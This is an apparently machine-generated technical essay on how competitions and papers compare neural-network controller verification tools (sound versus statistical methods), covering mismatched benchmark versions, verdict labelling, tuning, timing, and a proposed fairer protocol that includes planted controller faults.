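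The competition's rules also allow more than one version of a problem. The reports define a discrete-time version of each plant, which holds the state's rate of change constant during each time step. For the pendulum, the choice of version can change whether it meets the specification. Suppose the pendulum starts at the upper corner, θ = 1.175 and ω = 0.2, and decelerates at a constant 2.2 rad/s². In continuous time, it reaches θ = 1.00 after half a second and just meets the specification. In the discrete-time version, it is still at 1.03, because each step uses the velocity from the start of the step.

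Other differences come from how developers adapted a benchmark to their tool. In the unicycle benchmark, a small disturbance acts on the acceleration. JuliaReach's developers model it as an unknown constant, which excludes disturbances that change over time. The effect is minor here because the disturbance is at most 0.0001, so over 10 s it can change the speed by at most 0.001 and the position by about 0.005. With a larger disturbance, the simplification could change the verdict.

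For TORA with the sigmoid controller, the CROWN-Reach team noted in 2024 that the formula used in the competition was not the one printed in the report. The printed formula for the control input is 11 × output, where "output" is the network's output, while the team used 22 × (output − 0.5). Both give inputs between −11 and 11, but the printed formula requires a network with outputs between −1 and 1, and the team's requires outputs between 0 and 1. A newcomer who applied the printed formula to a network with outputs between 0 and 1 would analyse a controller that can push in only one direction.

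### What counts as a verdict

JuliaReach proved the same quadrotor result in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but its mark in the table changed, so a reader who only counted check marks would conclude that it had got worse. The 2024 table has a check mark for the quadrotor with a "small" initial set, in which each uncertain variable spans a hundredth of its full range and the volume is 10⁻¹² of the original. The 2025 and 2026 tables have a question mark in the same row, although JuliaReach still proves the specification for that small set in about 10 s. Its docking result changed from a check mark to a question mark in the same way.

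The newer labels are more accurate, but the organisers do not apply them to every tool. In the 2026 tables of Sasaki and colleagues, CORA still has a check mark for CartPole, with an asterisk on the benchmark's name, even though the initial set has only 2.6% of the original volume.

Standards for "falsified" also vary. CROWN-Reach accepts an ordinary simulation, without the validated enclosure that CORA and JuliaReach compute. GoTube's verdicts on the airplane and on the double pendulum with the more robust controller are based on computed sets that crossed a limit, which is not a counterexample. If the organisers required a violating trajectory and GoTube had none for these two cases, its total would fall from 22 of the 23 instances to 20, and CROWN-Reach, with 21, would have the most verdicts for 2024.

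immrax changes the problem more openly. Its developers state that the network acts continuously, and this reverses the verdict on the single pendulum. The way the controller works may explain why. When the loop holds the torque for 0.05 s, the torque comes from a reading at which the pendulum was further out. If the network pushes harder at larger angles, the held torque is slightly stronger than a continuously updated one, which could be enough to bring the pendulum back in time.

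In their 2025 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give the same explanation for immrax's "falsified" on attitude control. However, immrax's own section describes the benchmark as verified. The disagreement may come from the wording of the task, which requires the system to avoid an unsafe set but then says the aim is to show that "the above specification does not hold". If the immrax team took the specification to mean reaching the unsafe set, their "falsified" would mean that the system is safe, and the tools would agree.

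### Tuning and computing time

Each team may choose its own settings for each benchmark. In 2026, JuliaReach's absolute tolerance, which controls the precision of its plant step, ranged from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking. CORA's developers report that they tuned parameters for every benchmark in both 2025 and 2026. The published times cover only the final run, not the search for settings that succeed. The omitted time could be large, given how much CORA's quadrotor time fell in 2025.

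Tuning can weaken a statistical guarantee but not a sound one. If a team tries a hundred settings of a sound tool and only the last succeeds, the proof is as good as if the first had. But suppose a team using a statistical method tries ten tightness factors at 90% confidence, with fresh samples each time, and publishes whichever tube verifies the system. The chance that at least one of the ten tubes is faulty can be as high as 65%, and the faulty one may be the one that verifies. The team can avoid this by fixing the settings first and then doing one final run with new samples.

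GoTube's procedure of starting at low confidence and then raising it does not cause this problem, because GoTube publishes "verified" only if the run at the required confidence level succeeds in addition to the earlier one.

In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed an additional comparison on unseen benchmarks, for which developers could not tune their tools. The 2026 edition still reused the known benchmarks with individual settings. Developers can also read the earlier verdicts before they submit. These verdicts show which instances are worth more tuning, but they do not help anyone construct a false proof.

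The shared server removes one source of unfairness but not all. Its published specification lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach can use one to speed up its network bounds. Tools may also differ in how many of the server's 64 cores they use. On the double pendulum in 2026, JuliaReach took 825 s and CROWN-Reach 67 s. If JuliaReach used one core throughout and CROWN-Reach kept all 64 busy, JuliaReach used 825 core-seconds and CROWN-Reach about 4,300, so the slower tool may have done less computation. GoTube's 2024 run took 5.7 s, which is at most about 360 core-seconds, so GoTube would lead in both elapsed time and core-seconds.

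Differences between programming languages make the shortest times hard to compare. JuliaReach's developers report verdicts in less than a millisecond, and immrax took 0.03 s on the pendulum. Both tools compile their code when it first runs, and these times are probably too short to include compilation. GoTube's shortest run took 1.17 s. If GoTube's times include start-up and the others do not, the differences on small benchmarks are weak evidence about the algorithms.

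Failed attempts are even harder to compare. NNV's 2024 table lists 0 s for each of eight undecided instances, while CORA's lists 80 s for its failure on docking. If each table were averaged, the instances NNV could not solve would lower its average time.

### Comparisons outside the competition

Individual papers have fewer safeguards, because their authors choose the benchmarks, the rival tools and the settings. One issue is the age of the rival tools. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that DeepNNC was on average 37 to 768 times as fast as Sherlock, Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*. Sherlock had entered the first competition in 2019, and none of the three competed between 2024 and 2026. In the competition, NNV's time for the robust navigation controller fell to about a fifth of its earlier value in one year. Improvements of this size could remove much of a smaller advantage, but would not cancel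 a 768-fold one.

The original GoTube paper compared the tool with LRT-NG, Flow* and CAPD. That version of GoTube was limited to continuous-depth networks and to systems with a single controller, so it could not handle the competition's loops in general. The paper's results therefore do not show how GoTube compares with current tools on those loops. For example, CROWN-Reach uses Flow* for its plant step, but it also bounds the network separately and splits the initial set.

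Lew and colleagues describe their padded hull as more accurate and "significantly faster than prior work" in verifying a neural controller. Their evidence is a test on one small linear loop, which compared the hull with a simplified GoTube, a kernel method and only one sound method, ReachLP. CORA's method, which carries polynomial dependence between state and control through the network, appeared only in 2022, after their paper. The experiment is good evidence that sampling beats loose enclosures in two dimensions, but not that it beats the best sound tools available now.

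The two kinds of method also use different information. ReachLP needs the plant's equations and the network's weights. The padded hull needs only simulations to compute a set, but its guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant. Lew and colleagues justified their value by noting that the controller stabilises the loop, which a user with a true black box would not know. The total time should include the time to establish this constant, just as it should include the time to derive equations for a sound tool.

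Counting training time can reverse a ranking. In the 2024 quadcopter experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, computing the tube took less than three minutes, but training the surrogate took another 124. CROWN-Reach takes 58 minutes for the competition's quadrotor. The statistical method therefore seems about 20 times as fast if training is left out, but takes more than twice as long if it is included. This comparison is rough because the statistical experiment added noise, used a smaller initial set, and ran on a different computer.

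How much of the training time to count depends on the purpose. All of it counts if engineers want only one tube. If they want to check 50 specifications over the same horizon, they may be able to use one trained surrogate and one tube for all of them, which lowers the average time to about two and a half minutes per specification. A sound tool can also reuse an enclosure, unless a new specification requires greater precision.

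### What the benchmarks leave out

Supporters of statistical methods can object that the competition tests few of the situations these methods were designed for. The organisers acknowledge the problem in general terms, writing that "some tools may benefit more from the presented choice than others".

The organisers supply every plant as equations, for instance as a Matlab function, because most of the tools need them. GoTube would have an advantage on a system that exists only as a simulator, but the suite has no such system. Lew and colleagues regard the ability to work with complex simulators and arbitrary input sets as a key strength of sampling.

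Most of the horizons are also short. Eleven of the twelve benchmarks run for at most 50 control periods. CartPole runs for 500, and it is the only benchmark that GoTube alone verified in full. GoTube's developers attribute their results to the fact that its errors do not accumulate from one time step to the next. One benchmark is too few to show how the tools compare on long horizons, especially since CartPole's strict specification also makes it hard.

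The published running times also exclude the work of adapting each tool to the benchmarks. CORA and JuliaReach did not support VerticalCAS, which runs in discrete time and uses several networks, so each team wrote a separate algorithm for it. GoTube's developers report that their tool handled all the benchmarks automatically, although they ran VerticalCAS separately for each initial climb rate.

Hashemi and colleagues point out that when a method relies on known equations, its guarantees hold only for the model. If the real system behaves differently, both sound and statistical guarantees may fail. Their own guarantee allows for differences between simulator and reality, but the user has to choose how large a difference it covers, and simulation cannot establish that number. Engineers who use a sound tool face much the same choice when they add a bounded disturbance to represent model errors.

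These arguments justify a wider range of benchmarks, but on benchmarks where both approaches can be used, a 90% confidence level is still not equivalent to a proof.

### A fairer protocol

Comparisons would be fairer if every tool started from the same unambiguous problem. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single machine-readable file that defines the controller's connection to the plant, the control period and the specification. If the file also fixed the initial set, the disturbances and when the specification applies, most of the mismatches described above would disappear. A tool that solved a reduced or altered problem would get a separate row instead of a check mark. For coverage methods, the file would also have to define a distribution of initial states.

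Each statistical tool would then run at several confidence levels, such as 90%, 99% and 99.9999%, with settings fixed in advance and random seeds chosen by the organisers. The results would show how much computing time higher confidence adds on each benchmark. That time would be reported as both core-seconds and elapsed time, and would include simulation, training, compilation, the search for settings and any failed runs.

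The protocol would also have to measure tightness, because a loose tube can be quicker to compute, as GoTube's docking results suggest. The competition reports show pictures of the computed sets but do not compare their sizes. One option is to compare the strictest limit each tool can establish within a given time. For the pendulum, this would be the lowest upper limit on the angle between 0.5 and 1 s. These limits can be compared even when the tools use different set shapes, and they measure the part of the set that matters for the specification. For a statistical tool, the organisers would also test whether fresh trajectories stay within the limit, since a tube that misses states can seem tighter than it should.

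Finally, some benchmarks should contain a hidden unsafe region, since only an unsafe system can reveal a false "verified" result. The existing pendulum benchmark would work, because it is safe when the largest starting angle is 1.175 and unsafe in the upper corner when it is 1.2. The organisers could make the unsafe corner as small as they liked by choosing a secret value between the two.

For other benchmarks, they could plant a fault in the controller. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build a spike around a chosen value a of one input:

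s(x) = [max(0, x − a + δ) − 2 max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − δ)] / δ.

This is 1 at x = a and 0 wherever x is at least δ away from a. With d inputs, one further neuron computes

max(0, s₁ + … + s_d − (d − 1)),

which is positive only close to the chosen point. Adding a large multiple of it to the command makes the controller act wrongly there and nowhere else. If two initial variables each span a range of length 1 and δ is 0.005, the fault affects 0.005% of the initial set. A uniform sample of 1,375 starts would have only a 7% chance of including one of them.

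A sound tool must never verify a system with such a fault. A tool like GoTube, which claims to contain every trajectory with 90% confidence, may wrongly verify it in at most one run in ten. If GoTube made no such error in 29 runs, the organisers could conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate on that benchmark was below 10%. The 29 runs would take about a minute at GoTube's speed on the pendulum. A coverage method with ε = 0.01 may miss the fault every time and still meet its guarantee, so the organisers would have to judge it by how many fresh trajectories leave its tube.
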